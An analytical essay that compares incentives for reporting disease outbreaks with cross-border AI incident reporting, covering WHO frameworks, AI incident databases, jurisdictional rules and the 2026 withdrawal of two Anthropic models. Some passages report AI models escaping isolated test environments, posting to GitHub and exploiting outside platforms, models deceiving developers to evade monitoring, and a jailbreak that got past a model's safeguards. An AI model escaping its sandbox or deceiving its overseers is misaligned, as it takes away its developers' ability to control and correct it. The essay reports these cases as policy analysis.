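By early 2007, H5N1 bird flu had killed more people in Indonesia than in any other country. Indonesia had been sending virus samples free of charge to WHO's network of influenza laboratories. *Ethics and governance challenges related to genomic data sharing in southern Africa* (Moodley, Cengiz et al., 2022) reports that a journalist then told Indonesian officials that an Australian company planned to use the samples to develop a vaccine. No arrangement existed to give poorer countries access to the vaccine, and Indonesia stopped sending samples.

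The fear behind the refusal was reasonable. When the H1N1 pandemic came in 2009, rich countries had already reserved most of the early vaccine supply. But withholding samples endangered Indonesians too, because scientists need recent viruses to see whether bird flu is adapting to people. The refusal also exposed a gap in the IHR, which require governments to report outbreaks but do not clearly require them to share virus samples.

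After four years of negotiation, WHO's member states adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework in May 2011. It works through two sets of contracts and an annual payment:

1. A national laboratory sends an influenza virus with pandemic potential to WHO's network under a standard contract.
2. A vaccine maker that wants material from the network signs a separate contract with WHO. In it, the company typically promises to donate part of the vaccine it makes during the next influenza pandemic, or to sell part of it to WHO at an affordable price.
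3. Companies that use the network also pay a yearly contribution, which together comes to about half of the network's running costs.

The framework settled the diplomatic dispute, and the yearly payments have helped poorer countries improve their surveillance. Companies' promises to supply vaccine remain untested because they apply only in an influenza pandemic, and the last one began in 2009. Export restrictions could also prevent a company from keeping its promise. In 2021, India restricted exports of COVID-19 vaccine during its Delta wave, although other countries were relying on Indian factories.

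Another weakness is that the contracts attach to physical samples, so a company that can build what it needs from a published genome does not have to ask the network for anything. Moodley and colleagues point out that manufacturers began updating their COVID-19 vaccines as soon as scientists shared the Omicron sequence. By September 2022, parts of Europe and North America were using the new vaccines, while the countries that had first identified the variant expected to be among the last to receive them.

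### The unfinished annex to the Pandemic Agreement

The Pandemic Agreement, which the World Health Assembly adopted on 20 May 2025, would extend this exchange to other pathogens and to genetic sequences. In a pandemic emergency, participating manufacturers would make 20% of their vaccines, drugs and tests available to WHO as they produced them. They would donate at least half of that share and sell the rest at affordable prices. But states cannot sign the agreement until they adopt an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS), and 60 of them must then ratify the agreement for it to take effect.

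Negotiators missed their first deadline, and on 22 May 2026 the Assembly gave them another year. Buder (2026), in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, compares the two proposals under consideration that July, from the Africa Group and the European Union. Both include a WHO-coordinated laboratory network, recognised sequence databases and binding contracts. They differ on where to keep samples and data, the terms for using them, and when users start to owe something in return.

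WHO cannot hold a company to a contract if it doesn't know that the company used a pathogen's genetic data. If anyone can download a genome anonymously, a manufacturer can make a vaccine from it without promising anything. Requiring all users to register first would let WHO trace commercial users, but it may delay scientists in an emergency.

States also disagree about whether the annex should include standard contracts. In December 2025 more than 80 states, many of them African, submitted drafts. The alternative, setting only minimum requirements and letting WHO negotiate with each manufacturer later, would be quicker to agree on but would leave poorer countries unsure what they were getting in return. When talks resumed in September 2026, developing countries again pressed for binding contracts (Cullinan, 2026, *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*). At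 that point, the draft left open whether the annex should exclude influenza viruses (Ramakrishnan, 2026, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*).

After two more weeks of talks in November, Brazil's ambassador reported considerable progress on both access and benefits (News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026)). The annex was still unfinished in early December 2026, and the aim was to put it before the Assembly in May 2027 (WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026)).

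Even a finished annex might do little to persuade a ministry to report a small cluster. If the ministry thinks the cluster has a 1% chance of causing a pandemic, a promise of pandemic vaccines is worth only a hundredth of what it would be worth if a pandemic were certain. The country might also get the same vaccines if somebody else reported first, because WHO would allocate them according to need. And a share of production is worthless if nothing is being produced, as was the case for Bundibugyo virus vaccines when the 2026 epidemic began.

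The annex has a better chance of encouraging countries to share samples and genomes once an outbreak is public than of encouraging them to report it in the first place. These are separate decisions, and Indonesia's refusal to cooperate was about sharing.

### Credit for those who share genomes

Scientists who share a genome early risk seeing a better-equipped laboratory abroad publish the analysis first. GISAID, the database through which Botswana shared its Omicron sequences, began in 2008 in response to this worry. Its users must identify themselves, credit the laboratories that collected and sequenced the samples, and try to collaborate with them. Users may not pass the data to anyone who has not accepted these terms. GenBank in the United States and the European Nucleotide Archive impose no such conditions.

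GISAID's rules address a real epistemic wrong by making it harder to treat local scientists as mere collectors. African scientists have reason to want this protection. Moodley and colleagues, including Tulio de Oliveira, write that about 50,000 samples left West Africa without consent or export permits during the Ebola epidemic that began in 2013. They add that the Belgian microbiologist Peter Piot long received sole credit for discovering Ebola in 1976, although the Congolese microbiologist Jean-Jacques Muyembe-Tamfum had sent the blood samples to Belgium.

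Prominent scientists in Europe and North America have called for open databases instead. They argue that GISAID's limits on resharing slow down research on new variants, because a team cannot freely publish the sequences it used for others to check. Rules that protect small laboratories from exploitation can also shield powerful governments from scrutiny. In March 2023, GISAID suspended several scientists who had analysed Chinese genetic data from the Wuhan market linked to many early COVID-19 cases, saying that they had broken its terms. The scientists said they had followed the rules and had offered to collaborate.

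Control of the GISAID database is a separate problem from credit for the data in it. In 2022, Indonesia and China were the only low- or middle-income countries represented in its governing bodies. Moodley and colleagues recommend adding African researchers to GISAID's board and using permanent identifiers that link each dataset to the people who produced it.

Almost every African country shared coronavirus genomes through GISAID, which suggests they found its terms acceptable, but nobody knows how many would have used an open database in the same emergency. Credit also goes to scientists, but a travel ban mostly hurts people who will never be named on a paper. After the Omicron announcement, some scientists in southern Africa also received death threats, and others faced anger from local people who blamed them for the bans.

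### Money for countries that report

Broberg (2020) argues in *A Critical Appraisal of the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations (2005)* that the weakest states should be rewarded for complying with the IHR rather than punished for failing to, because other countries get most of the benefit when one of these states contains an outbreak.

The World Bank's Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility was designed to send money to poor countries quickly, after aid had reached West Africa too slowly in 2014. In 2017 the Bank sold $320 million of bonds and arranged similar contracts worth another $105 million. Investors earned high interest but would lose some or all of their money if an outbreak met certain conditions. The Bank would then pass that money on to poor countries.

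The conditions protected investors from paying for outbreaks that might soon fade. For Ebola, they included at least 250 deaths, with at least 20 in a second country. The epidemic that began in eastern Congo in 2018 killed more than 2,200 people but very few across the border, so the bonds paid nothing, although a separate cash fund contributed. For a coronavirus, investors owed nothing until 12 weeks after the outbreak began, and then only if it was still growing. COVID-19 met the conditions only in April 2020, a month after WHO had called it a pandemic. The facility then paid about $196 million to 64 countries, and the Bank did not renew it.

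The facility was even less suited to encouraging early reports. Its bonds paid out only after an outbreak had caused deaths and spread internationally, so a government that reported its first cases and stopped the outbreak would have received nothing from them.

Its successor, the Pandemic Fund, pays for preparation instead. Fletcher (2026) reports in *The Crisis That Didn't Happen* that it awarded $499.6 million to 20 projects in February 2026. Laboratories and trained staff help countries that cannot detect outbreaks, but they do not change what a government loses by announcing one. According to the British government statement *UK Pledges Up to £100 Million to CEPI* (2026), the World Bank's proposed Day Zero Financing Framework would give countries access to money for vaccines and treatments when warning signs first appear.

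In October 2026, ten specialists in health, law and insurance proposed a fund that would pay countries for reporting outbreaks. Their plan appeared in Think Global Health's *Could Economic Incentives Encourage Faster Outbreak Reporting?* A PHEIC or pandemic emergency would trigger a fixed payment within days, without waiting for the damage to be assessed. Poorer countries would get more, and rich countries would get nothing. The specialists compare the payments to the compensation that governments give farmers for diseased livestock.

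A WHO emergency declaration is a simple trigger for payments and hard to dispute. It would also bring money when countries often need it most, since most restrictions on West Africa in 2014 followed WHO's declaration. In 2026, Congo and Uganda could have received money within days, because WHO declared an emergency two days after they announced their outbreaks.

But the fund would not have paid South Africa and Botswana for reporting Omicron, the proposal's own leading example. COVID-19 had already been a PHEIC for almost two years, so there was no new declaration to trigger a payment. The fund would need a separate rule for dangerous variants. It would also need to check when a government first knew about an outbreak, or it would pay governments that hid one until WHO found out.

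The size of the payment depends on whether it is meant to encourage reporting or to compensate the country fairly. If a country expects to lose £100 million by reporting a variant and £80 million by waiting for someone else to find it, a guaranteed payment of just over £20 million would make reporting the better choice. Fairness might require the full £100 million. If the payment is made only when a PHEIC is declared, and the country thinks that only one such report in ten leads to one, the payment would have to exceed £200 million to have the same effect. A smaller payment for every confirmed report of an unusual event might therefore work better, though governments could then profit by reporting trivial events.

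### Africa CDC's declarations and appeals

Africa CDC can declare a public health emergency of continental security without waiting for WHO. It did so for mpox on 13 August 2024, a day before WHO declared a PHEIC, and for Ebola on 18 May 2026, a day after WHO. These declarations can draw African leaders' attention and help raise money, but they do not oblige governments elsewhere to send aid or keep their borders open.

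Africa CDC also defends countries that report outbreaks. In *U.S. Travel Restrictions Related to the Bundibugyo Ebola Outbreak*, it accepted that governments have a right to protect their people but objected to broad travel restrictions as a main tool. It asked all countries, "within Africa and globally", to avoid unnecessary restrictions. This was only a request, and several of its own members restricted travel too.

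Rwanda's outbreak of Marburg virus, a relative of Ebola, offers only uncertain support for this approach. In 2024 the United States screened travellers from Rwanda and advised Americans against non-essential trips there, but did not ban entry. Africa CDC condemned even these measures, according to an earlier article in Think Global Health. Rwanda had 66 confirmed cases and 15 deaths. Uganda's Ebola outbreak in 2026 was much smaller, yet the United States banned travellers from there.

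Africa CDC spoke up both times, so its support does not explain the difference. By 2026 a different American administration was in office, and Uganda bordered a far larger epidemic. The agency can lend credibility to a small health ministry whose figures foreigners doubt, but that is less useful when a foreign government accepts the figures and closes the border anyway.

### The evidence behind each remedy

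No controlled trial has tested any of these remedies. The ranking below also includes the vaccines that WHO's partners supplied in return for meningitis reports and WHO's power to publish without a government's consent, because both are better supported by evidence than most of the newer ideas.

| Rank | Remedy | Evidence that it changes reporting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Vaccines in return for meningitis reports | More countries reported meningitis after 1996, with no similar rise for measles |
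| 2 | WHO's power to publish | Reports about isolated countries rose after 2005, but the size of the rise depends on the method |
| 3 | Vaccine shares in return for virus samples | Indonesia's refusal shows that terms matter for samples, but says little about notification |
| 4 | Credit through GISAID | Wide use in Africa, with no comparison |
| 5 | A fund for early reporters | None yet, though the meningitis results support the principle |
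| 6 | Africa CDC's declarations and appeals | None, and no clear effect on American restrictions |
| 7 | Article 43 | None, and governments have repeatedly imposed bans despite it |

The fund ranks low because nobody has tried it, whereas Article 43 has had almost two decades to work. Donors could gather better evidence by starting the fund in randomly chosen regions a few years before the others and comparing how quickly governments in each group notify WHO.

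## How AI risks are reported across borders and whose reports count

The International Health Regulations require a government that finds a dangerous outbreak to notify WHO, but AI has no equivalent. Instead, companies report to regulators in a few jurisdictions, public databases collect news stories, and panels of scientists summarise research for governments. Someone in Lagos harmed by an AI system can submit a report to a public database, but no foreign regulator has to read it.

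### The channels in December 2026

| Channel | Who reports | To whom | About what |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Companies that provide the systems | National regulators | Deaths and other serious harm |
| EU AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | Companies that develop the models | European AI Office | Deaths and other serious harm |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most advanced models; the public may report too | California's Office of Emergency Services | Catastrophic harm and some losses of control |
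| OECD common reporting framework | Whoever a government chooses | Whichever body the government chooses | Actual and potential harm |
| Public incident databases | Journalists and volunteers | Database editors or software | Alleged harm and often near misses |
| International AI Safety Report | Scientists | Governments and the public | Research on the risks of general-purpose AI |
| UN scientific panel on AI | Forty appointed experts | UN member states | Research on AI's risks and benefits |

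The European Union has the most detailed reporting duties. Its AI Act gives providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days to report a death and 15 days to report other serious incidents, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026). Developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" must report to the European AI Office "without undue delay". The EU's code of practice sets specific deadlines for these reports, but it binds only the companies that sign it. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amendment to the Act, postponed the main rules for high-risk systems until at least December 2027, so national regulators may receive few reports before then.

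California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers of these models have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers must also send the state a summary of any catastrophic risks from their internal use of the models, normally every three months, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. CalMatters (2025) reports that the public cannot obtain the incident reports through records requests. New York and Illinois have since enacted frontier AI laws that also cover incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

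The other channels do not require anyone to report incidents. The OECD's framework lists 29 pieces of information that a report can contain, so that countries that adopt it can compare incidents. The OECD also runs a monitor that scans the news. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day, and language models then identify events involving harm or potential harm from AI. Two other large collections, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository, accept submissions from anyone.

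No rule widely in force appears to require one state to notify another of an AI incident. The EU's AI Act comes closest, because it requires a national regulator that learns of a serious incident with a high-risk system to notify the European Commission immediately. But the Act does not require the Commission to warn Kenya about a failure in a model that Kenyans also use. SB 53 lets California pass reports to the federal government but does not require it to tell anyone abroad. The only binding international treaty on AI, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention of 2024, requires its parties to exchange information about AI's significant effects "as appropriate". It sets no deadline and does not specify which events a party must disclose.

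### What the mapping of twenty jurisdictions counted

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* examined the rules in force on 30 July 2026 in the EU and 19 other jurisdictions, including India, Japan, Kenya and the United Kingdom. None of them hosts a developer of the most advanced models. Of the study's 105 records on serious-incident reporting, only 27 are provisions that require or recommend some kind of report, and the other 78 are "confirmed absences".

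Most of these 78 absences probably mark a single document that contains nothing on reporting, not a country without rules. The researchers' written procedure describes an absence as a finding about a whole jurisdiction, but 20 jurisdictions could not produce 78 such findings. The study covers 101 documents, and a record normally covers one section of a law, guideline or strategy. A government that publishes many guidelines can therefore have many absences. The United Kingdom, for example, has 16 documents in the study and only two reporting provisions.

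Of the 20 jurisdictions in the sample, eight have no provision on reporting serious incidents caused by general-purpose AI: Canada, Chile, Nigeria, Peru, South Africa, Switzerland, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates. France and Germany have none of their own but are bound by EU law. The remaining ten, including the EU itself, have at least one, though these are often weak. Of the 27 provisions, 19 set no consequence for failing to report. Only three set both a deadline and a consequence. Two of those are EU rules, and the third gives Brazilian courts 72 hours to report problems with their own use of generative AI. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction in the sample legally requires companies that provide AI models or systems to report serious incidents.

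The count leaves out near misses, military uses and laws that govern technology in general. A Canadian hospital whose AI system leaked patient records might still have to report the leak under privacy law, but that law would not apply if the system misdiagnosed a patient. The researchers also built their tests partly from EU and OECD definitions, which they acknowledge helps explain why the EU scores best.

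Most of the world's AI use falls outside any duty to report, as Mengesha, Owen and colleagues point out in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (2026). They slightly overstate the gap when they write that, as of May, no jurisdiction beyond the EU, California and New York required or even encouraged AI-specific reporting, given the Brazilian rule and India's plans for a national database.

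Even a country with such a duty may see only part of a problem. Under every provision in the mapping, one company or public body reports on its own systems. If three chatbots from three companies all gave dangerous medical advice in Swahili, no body in the sample would be responsible for combining the reports.

### Where database entries come from

*Strengthening AI Incident Monitoring and Reporting in Africa for Global AI Safety* (Iradukunda, 2026) reports that incidents from African countries made up about 1.3% of entries in the OECD's monitor and 4.2% in the AI Incident Database between February 2020 and July 2026. Nearly a fifth of the world's people live in Africa, but population is a poor guide to how many incidents to expect, because people who seldom use AI will have fewer incidents with it. Both databases cover the same continent over the same years, so the number of incidents there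 cannot explain why one share is about three times the other. Part of the reason may be that the AI Incident Database scans African news sources and fact-checking services, whereas the OECD's monitor relies on "reputable international news outlets". The two also define incidents differently.

When Agarwal and Nene examined the AIAAIC Repository in May 2024 for *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025), the United States accounted for 46.9% of its 905 incidents, the United Kingdom for 6.5%, China for 5.9% and India for 2.3%. These figures partly reflect where AI companies are, because the repository's country field can refer to where an incident originated as well as where it did harm. Agarwal and Nene also found that four named people had submitted about half of the entries in the AI Incident Database, and that its most common sources were American and British publications,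 led by *The Guardian*.

Neither study counts entries by language, but *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which examines 1,331 incidents involving children, describes all three collections as relying mostly on English-language news, legal and regulatory sources. It also notes that every account in them came through a third party, such as a journalist or a lawyer, rather than from a child. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) adds that the databases over-represent large English-speaking companies.

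The amount of harm an entry represents also varies. Mengesha and colleagues found 12 entries in the AI Incident Database for 2025 involving chatbots that had encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. Together, these entries covered an estimated 10,014 to 110,025 such conversations. A country's share of entries could therefore differ greatly from its share of harm.

### Who sits on the expert panels

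The two international panels review research and do not investigate individual incidents. Who sits on them still matters, because members decide which risks the evidence supports and which deserve more study.

Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report after a summit in Britain in 2023, and the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. For the first full edition, in January 2025, 30 countries each nominated a member of its advisory panel, as did the EU, the UN and the OECD. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda were the only African countries among the 30. Countries had a more equal voice on the panel than in the databases, though its members commented on a text that other scientists wrote.

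The UN General Assembly created its own panel in August 2025 and appointed the 40 members in February 2026, by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The rules call for geographical balance and allow no more than two members of the same nationality or affiliation. They prevent the imbalance WHO acknowledged in its antimicrobial resistance committee, but they cannot ensure that the panel has much evidence from poorer countries to review, so a member from Senegal may find no research on AI fraud in Wolof to assess.

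The group that negotiates binding rules can be narrower. Eleven non-member states helped negotiate the Council of Europe's AI convention, including five from Latin America but none from Africa. Cameroon and Ghana joined the responsible committee as observers only in 2025, after the text was final.

### Three reasons for a missing report

A country may have few entries because few incidents happen there, because nobody detects or files them, or because those who receive the reports discount them. The number of entries cannot show which, as these three invented countries illustrate:

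| Country | Incidents | Reports filed | Reports accepted | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few incidents | 20 | 50%, or 10 | 100% | 10 |
| Weak detection | 200 | 5%, or 10 | 100% | 10 |
| Discounted reports | 200 | 50%, or 100 | 10% | 10 |

The first country may not need to do anything. The second needs investigators, and the third needs the people who run the database to judge its reports more fairly.

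Lower use of AI probably explains some of Africa's small share. But Iradukunda cites research showing that models tend to be less safe in languages with little training data, including many African ones, so each use in Africa may carry more risk. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) label harms with no recorded cases "No Evidenced Occurrence", which leaves open whether any have happened.

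There is better evidence that many incidents go undetected. Most of the African entries concern deepfakes, scams and fraud, which victims and fact-checkers can see. Errors inside a hospital or a benefits office are much harder for outsiders to find. Automated monitoring by companies would not catch all the incidents that outsiders miss. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than software, reported 38.3% of incidents.

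The use of AI by Boko Haram, a jihadist group based in Nigeria, shows how long detection can take. In July 2026 Antonia Juelich, a specialist in technology and terrorism, published a report through Cambridge University based on interviews with more than 20 former members. They described using chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek to further the group's aims. Juelich had worked on the subject for almost a decade and said she had to build a great deal of trust to get people to talk (*How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror (2026)*). Most of the AI use she described dated from 2024, according to the security association ASIS. The OECD's monitor has an entry on the case dated 11 July 2026, soon after the report came out.

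Those two years do not show that anyone had rejected an earlier warning. Former fighters had good reasons not to contact a database, and few researchers could have found them. AI companies replied that their safeguards had improved since 2024. They may be giving themselves too much credit, but the age of the evidence is a specific objection that has nothing to do with Nigeria, and new tests could check whether it holds.

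Evidence on discounted reports is hard to find. Editors at the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository review submissions before publishing them, so they could in principle treat African reports more sceptically. Agarwal and Nene counted only published entries, so their counts do not show whose submissions the editors rejected. Iradukunda, who studies AI governance in the Global South, blames the gap on weak monitoring in Africa rather than on the databases. Her article appeared on the AI Incident Database's blog, where criticising the database would have been awkward, but her explanation fits the evidence. The database's editors could test her explanation by publishing how many submissions they receive and accept from each country.

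### Catastrophic harm and ordinary harm

Even when everyone believes a report, the event it describes may fall outside the definition of an AI incident. The OECD counts an event as an AI incident if the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to certain harms, including injury to people, disruption of critical infrastructure and damage to property or communities. If the event could plausibly lead to such harm but hasn't, the OECD calls it a "hazard".

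SB 53 focuses on catastrophic risk, which a California Legislature analysis of the bill describes as a risk of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The harm must come from a single incident involving one of these dangers: a model helps with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; it commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or it evades its developer's or user's control.

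Suppose that a chatbot helps a Boko Haram member to improve a bomb made from ordinary explosives, and the bomb kills 12 people at a market in northern Nigeria. The definitions would apply as follows:

| Definition or duty | Is the attack covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| OECD incident | Yes | The use of an AI system indirectly led to deaths |
| EU duty for high-risk systems | No | A general chatbot is not normally a high-risk system, and providers report to the EU country where the incident occurred |
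| EU duty for the most powerful models | Probably, if the developer learns of it | The Act covers deaths that AI causes indirectly and does not say they must occur in the EU |
| SB 53 | No | There are too few deaths, and ordinary explosives are not on the list |

If the bomb had killed 60 people, the attack would still not count as a catastrophe under California's law. It would pass the threshold of 50 but would not involve a danger on the law's list. Ten attacks that killed 12 people each would not count either, because the law treats each one separately. The OECD's definition covers all these attacks, but it does not require the chatbot's developer to report them to anyone.

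California's definition is broader in one respect. Even if nobody is hurt, a developer must report a model that deceives the developer to evade monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and materially increases catastrophic risk. The OECD would class the same event as a hazard at most. But most escapes by AI models do not meet California's conditions. In July 2026, according to KQED, OpenAI disclosed that an unreleased model had escaped its isolated test environment and posted to GitHub, a code-sharing website. California requires developers to report such an escape only if it causes death or injury or involves deception that meets the conditions above.

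*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) recommends expanding California's incident reporting rules after dozens of recent cases in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms.

A high threshold has advantages. An emergency office that received every complaint about a chatbot could miss the one report that mattered, and police and intelligence services already investigate bombings. The threshold also leaves out most of the harm that AI does to Californians, so it was not designed to exclude Nigerians. But people in northern Nigeria, unlike Californians, cannot vote for legislators who promise to change it. If the threshold means that the developer never has to tell anyone about attacks like the one at the market, critics could reasonably call this a hermeneutical injustice, because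 the people harmed by what the definition omits had no say in it. To make the case, they would need to show that a report would have led to better safeguards.

### Whether anyone has dismissed a report because of its origin

Iradukunda, Agarwal and Nene, and Mengesha and colleagues all describe whose incidents are missing from the databases, but none of them gives a case in which someone believed a report of an AI risk less because of the country it came from. This may still happen without being visible, because SB 53 reports are confidential and an editor who rejects a submission out of prejudice is unlikely to say so. The evidence shows that some countries are under-represented, but it does not prove testimonial injustice, which requires that someone disbelieve a report out of prejudice.

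Testimonial injustice can occur even when nobody has been asked to testify. Fricker calls it "pre-emptive" when prejudice stops people from asking members of a group what they know. If the editors of a database ignored Nigerian newspapers because they assumed Nigerian journalists were unreliable, they would do those journalists an injustice without rejecting a single report. But editors might also leave out Hausa newspapers because they read only English or have no money for translators, so the omission alone would not show prejudice. The AI Incident Database does scan African sources, which counts against accusing it of pre-emptive injustice.

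The nearest documented case is older and concerns the algorithms that decide which posts people see on Facebook. From 2013, researchers and activists warned the company that posts were stirring up hatred against Muslims in Myanmar, including the Rohingya minority. Reuters later reported that in early 2015 only two of the people reviewing posts for Facebook could speak Burmese. In 2017 the army drove hundreds of thousands of Rohingya out of the country. United Nations investigators called Facebook's response to hate speech "slow and ineffective", and Amnesty International concluded in 2022 that the company's algorithms had amplified the hatred. Several of the people who had warned Facebook were Australian or American, so prejudice against Burmese speakers cannot fully explain why it did so little. The company seems to have given Myanmar a low priority no matter who warned it.

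## What carries over from outbreak reporting to AI risk reporting

Arguments about AI need to distinguish people who report risks in their employer's product from people who report them from outside. Arguments about outbreaks rarely need this distinction, because a health ministry that reports a virus has not usually created it. The activists who warned Facebook about Myanmar had not built its algorithms, but a Facebook engineer who raised the same alarm would have been reporting on her employer's product, and perhaps on her own work.

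The case for protecting countries that report outbreaks has four premises and a conclusion, none of which mentions disease:

1. Early warning depends on people who know something that others do not.
2. These people bear costs when they disclose it.
3. The costs make them less likely to disclose it.
4. The costs buy everyone else little protection.
5. Therefore, others should shield them from the costs.

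The conclusion needs one more premise, that the reporter isn't responsible for the danger. Suppose a company carelessly poisons a river and reports it. A fine won't clean the river and may discourage other companies from reporting, so all four premises could be true, yet most people would still want to fine the company. The argument works for South Africa because the country did nothing to cause Omicron. With AI, the added premise holds for some reporters but not others.

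### Four kinds of reporter

| Reporter | Knows something others do not? | Bears costs for disclosing it? | Do the costs reduce disclosure? | Do the costs buy little protection? | Free of blame for the danger? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of the AI system | Yes, usually the most | Yes | Probably | Often not | Often not |
| State that hosts the developer | Sometimes | Some | Possibly | Uncertain | Partly |
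| State that observes harm from a foreign system | Yes, about local harm | Potentially | Untested | Usually | Yes |
| Independent researcher | Sometimes | Potentially | Probably, for some | Usually | Yes |

Developers fit the first premise best. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's disclosure that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Nobody outside the company could have counted them. The paper argues that developers see most dangers first but have the least institutional incentive to report them, and that reporting should therefore be compulsory. Compulsory reporting is a different remedy from protecting those who report.

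Developers differ most from South Africa on the fourth premise. A travel ban does not affect the epidemic abroad, but a developer that runs a dangerous model on its own servers can switch it off for every user at once. The withdrawal that protects the public also causes the developer's financial loss, so shielding the developer from that loss would mean leaving the model on sale. However, a developer that has published a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, cannot recall the copies. Withdrawing one model also achieves little if rival models can do the same harm.

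A state that hosts developers is in an intermediate position. The US government may learn of a flaw in an American model before other governments do. If it tells them, they may buy fewer American models. But it can order the company to fix the flaw, whereas South Africa had no such power over a virus, and it chose the rules under which the company released the model. In *The Many Open Questions* (2026), Conner notes that the administration had not published its framework for reviewing powerful models, and that nobody outside the administration knew whether the framework stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, those governments will depend more on what Washington chooses to tell them.

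The closest parallel to South Africa's position in AI risk reporting is a state that observes harm from a system built elsewhere. Suppose a central bank finds that a foreign chatbot is helping fraudsters empty savings accounts. The bank cannot repair the chatbot, but it has victims' complaints that the developer has never seen. If it publishes them, foreign investors may conclude that the country's banks are unsafe, and the developer may withdraw the chatbot from the country. Neither reaction would protect people elsewhere who use the same chatbot.

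Such a state might also fear losing access to new models. In spring 2026 foreign governments and businesses sought access to Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic that is unusually good at finding security flaws in software. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the US government approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them overseas, that would get access. A government whose banks hope to join such a list has a motive to avoid embarrassing the developer or the US government. This motive does not show that any government has kept quiet.

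Independent researchers also fit the comparison well. To test a model's safeguards, they may have to break its terms of use, so the company could close their accounts or sue them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended safe harbours for outside evaluators, rules that shield people who report in good faith from specified penalties. It also recommended protection for whistleblowers inside companies.

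Researchers who publish their findings about AI risks can make the danger worse in a way that South Africa could not by sharing its Omicron genomes. Nobody could quickly use the genomes to infect more people, but a researcher who posts a working method of bypassing a model's safeguards may help criminals before the developer can respond. A safe harbour should therefore protect researchers who give the developer time to fix the problem before they publish, and those who publish after the developer ignores them.

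### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department imposed controls that led Anthropic to withdraw its two most powerful models. Anthropic had repeatedly warned that models of this class had dangerous hacking skills, but the sequence of events does not support the view that the government punished it for its openness.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, both built on the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a "jailbreak", a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past its safeguards, and Amazon told Anthropic about it.

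According to Herrera and Nolan, Amazon chief executive Andy Jassy mentioned the finding on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so that day. An Anthropic source told Axios that officials phoned the company at 1 p.m. on 12 June and gave it 90 minutes to take the models down (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). That evening the commerce secretary placed both models under export controls, which barred foreign nationals from using them without government approval, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had cut off everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

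Anthropic and the administration dispute what happened during those hours. An official quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) says that the administration acted after another company claimed to have bypassed the safeguards and Anthropic would not pause the release. A senior official quoted in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) also blamed Anthropic's reaction to the concerns. A source close to Anthropic denies that it refused to resolve the issue. But both sides agree that another company's report came first, so Anthropic's own disclosures did not trigger the controls.

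Two of those disclosures may have made officials more willing to act. Anthropic had told them it had added about 50 organisations to the approved list of 111. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. Herrera and Nolan, citing *The Washington Post*, write that this damaged trust, and that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency controls before Fable's release. The officials seem to have objected to what Anthropic had done rather than to being told about it, but a less open company might have kept their trust longer.

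Anthropic had also said at Fable's launch that people would probably find ways around its safeguards. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), an official complains that the company knew this could happen and released the model anyway. Anthropic replies that the government had explicitly approved the release. A developer that reads the official's complaint might include fewer warnings with its next model. This later use of the warning against Anthropic is the closest the episode comes to penalised disclosure, but no account says that the warning prompted the controls.

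Amazon, the company that did report the problem, suffered no formal penalty. It had money at stake as an investor in Anthropic, and some of its employees joked that it had "snitched", but the government placed the burden on the company Amazon reported, so this was not a case of a company being punished for disclosing a problem.

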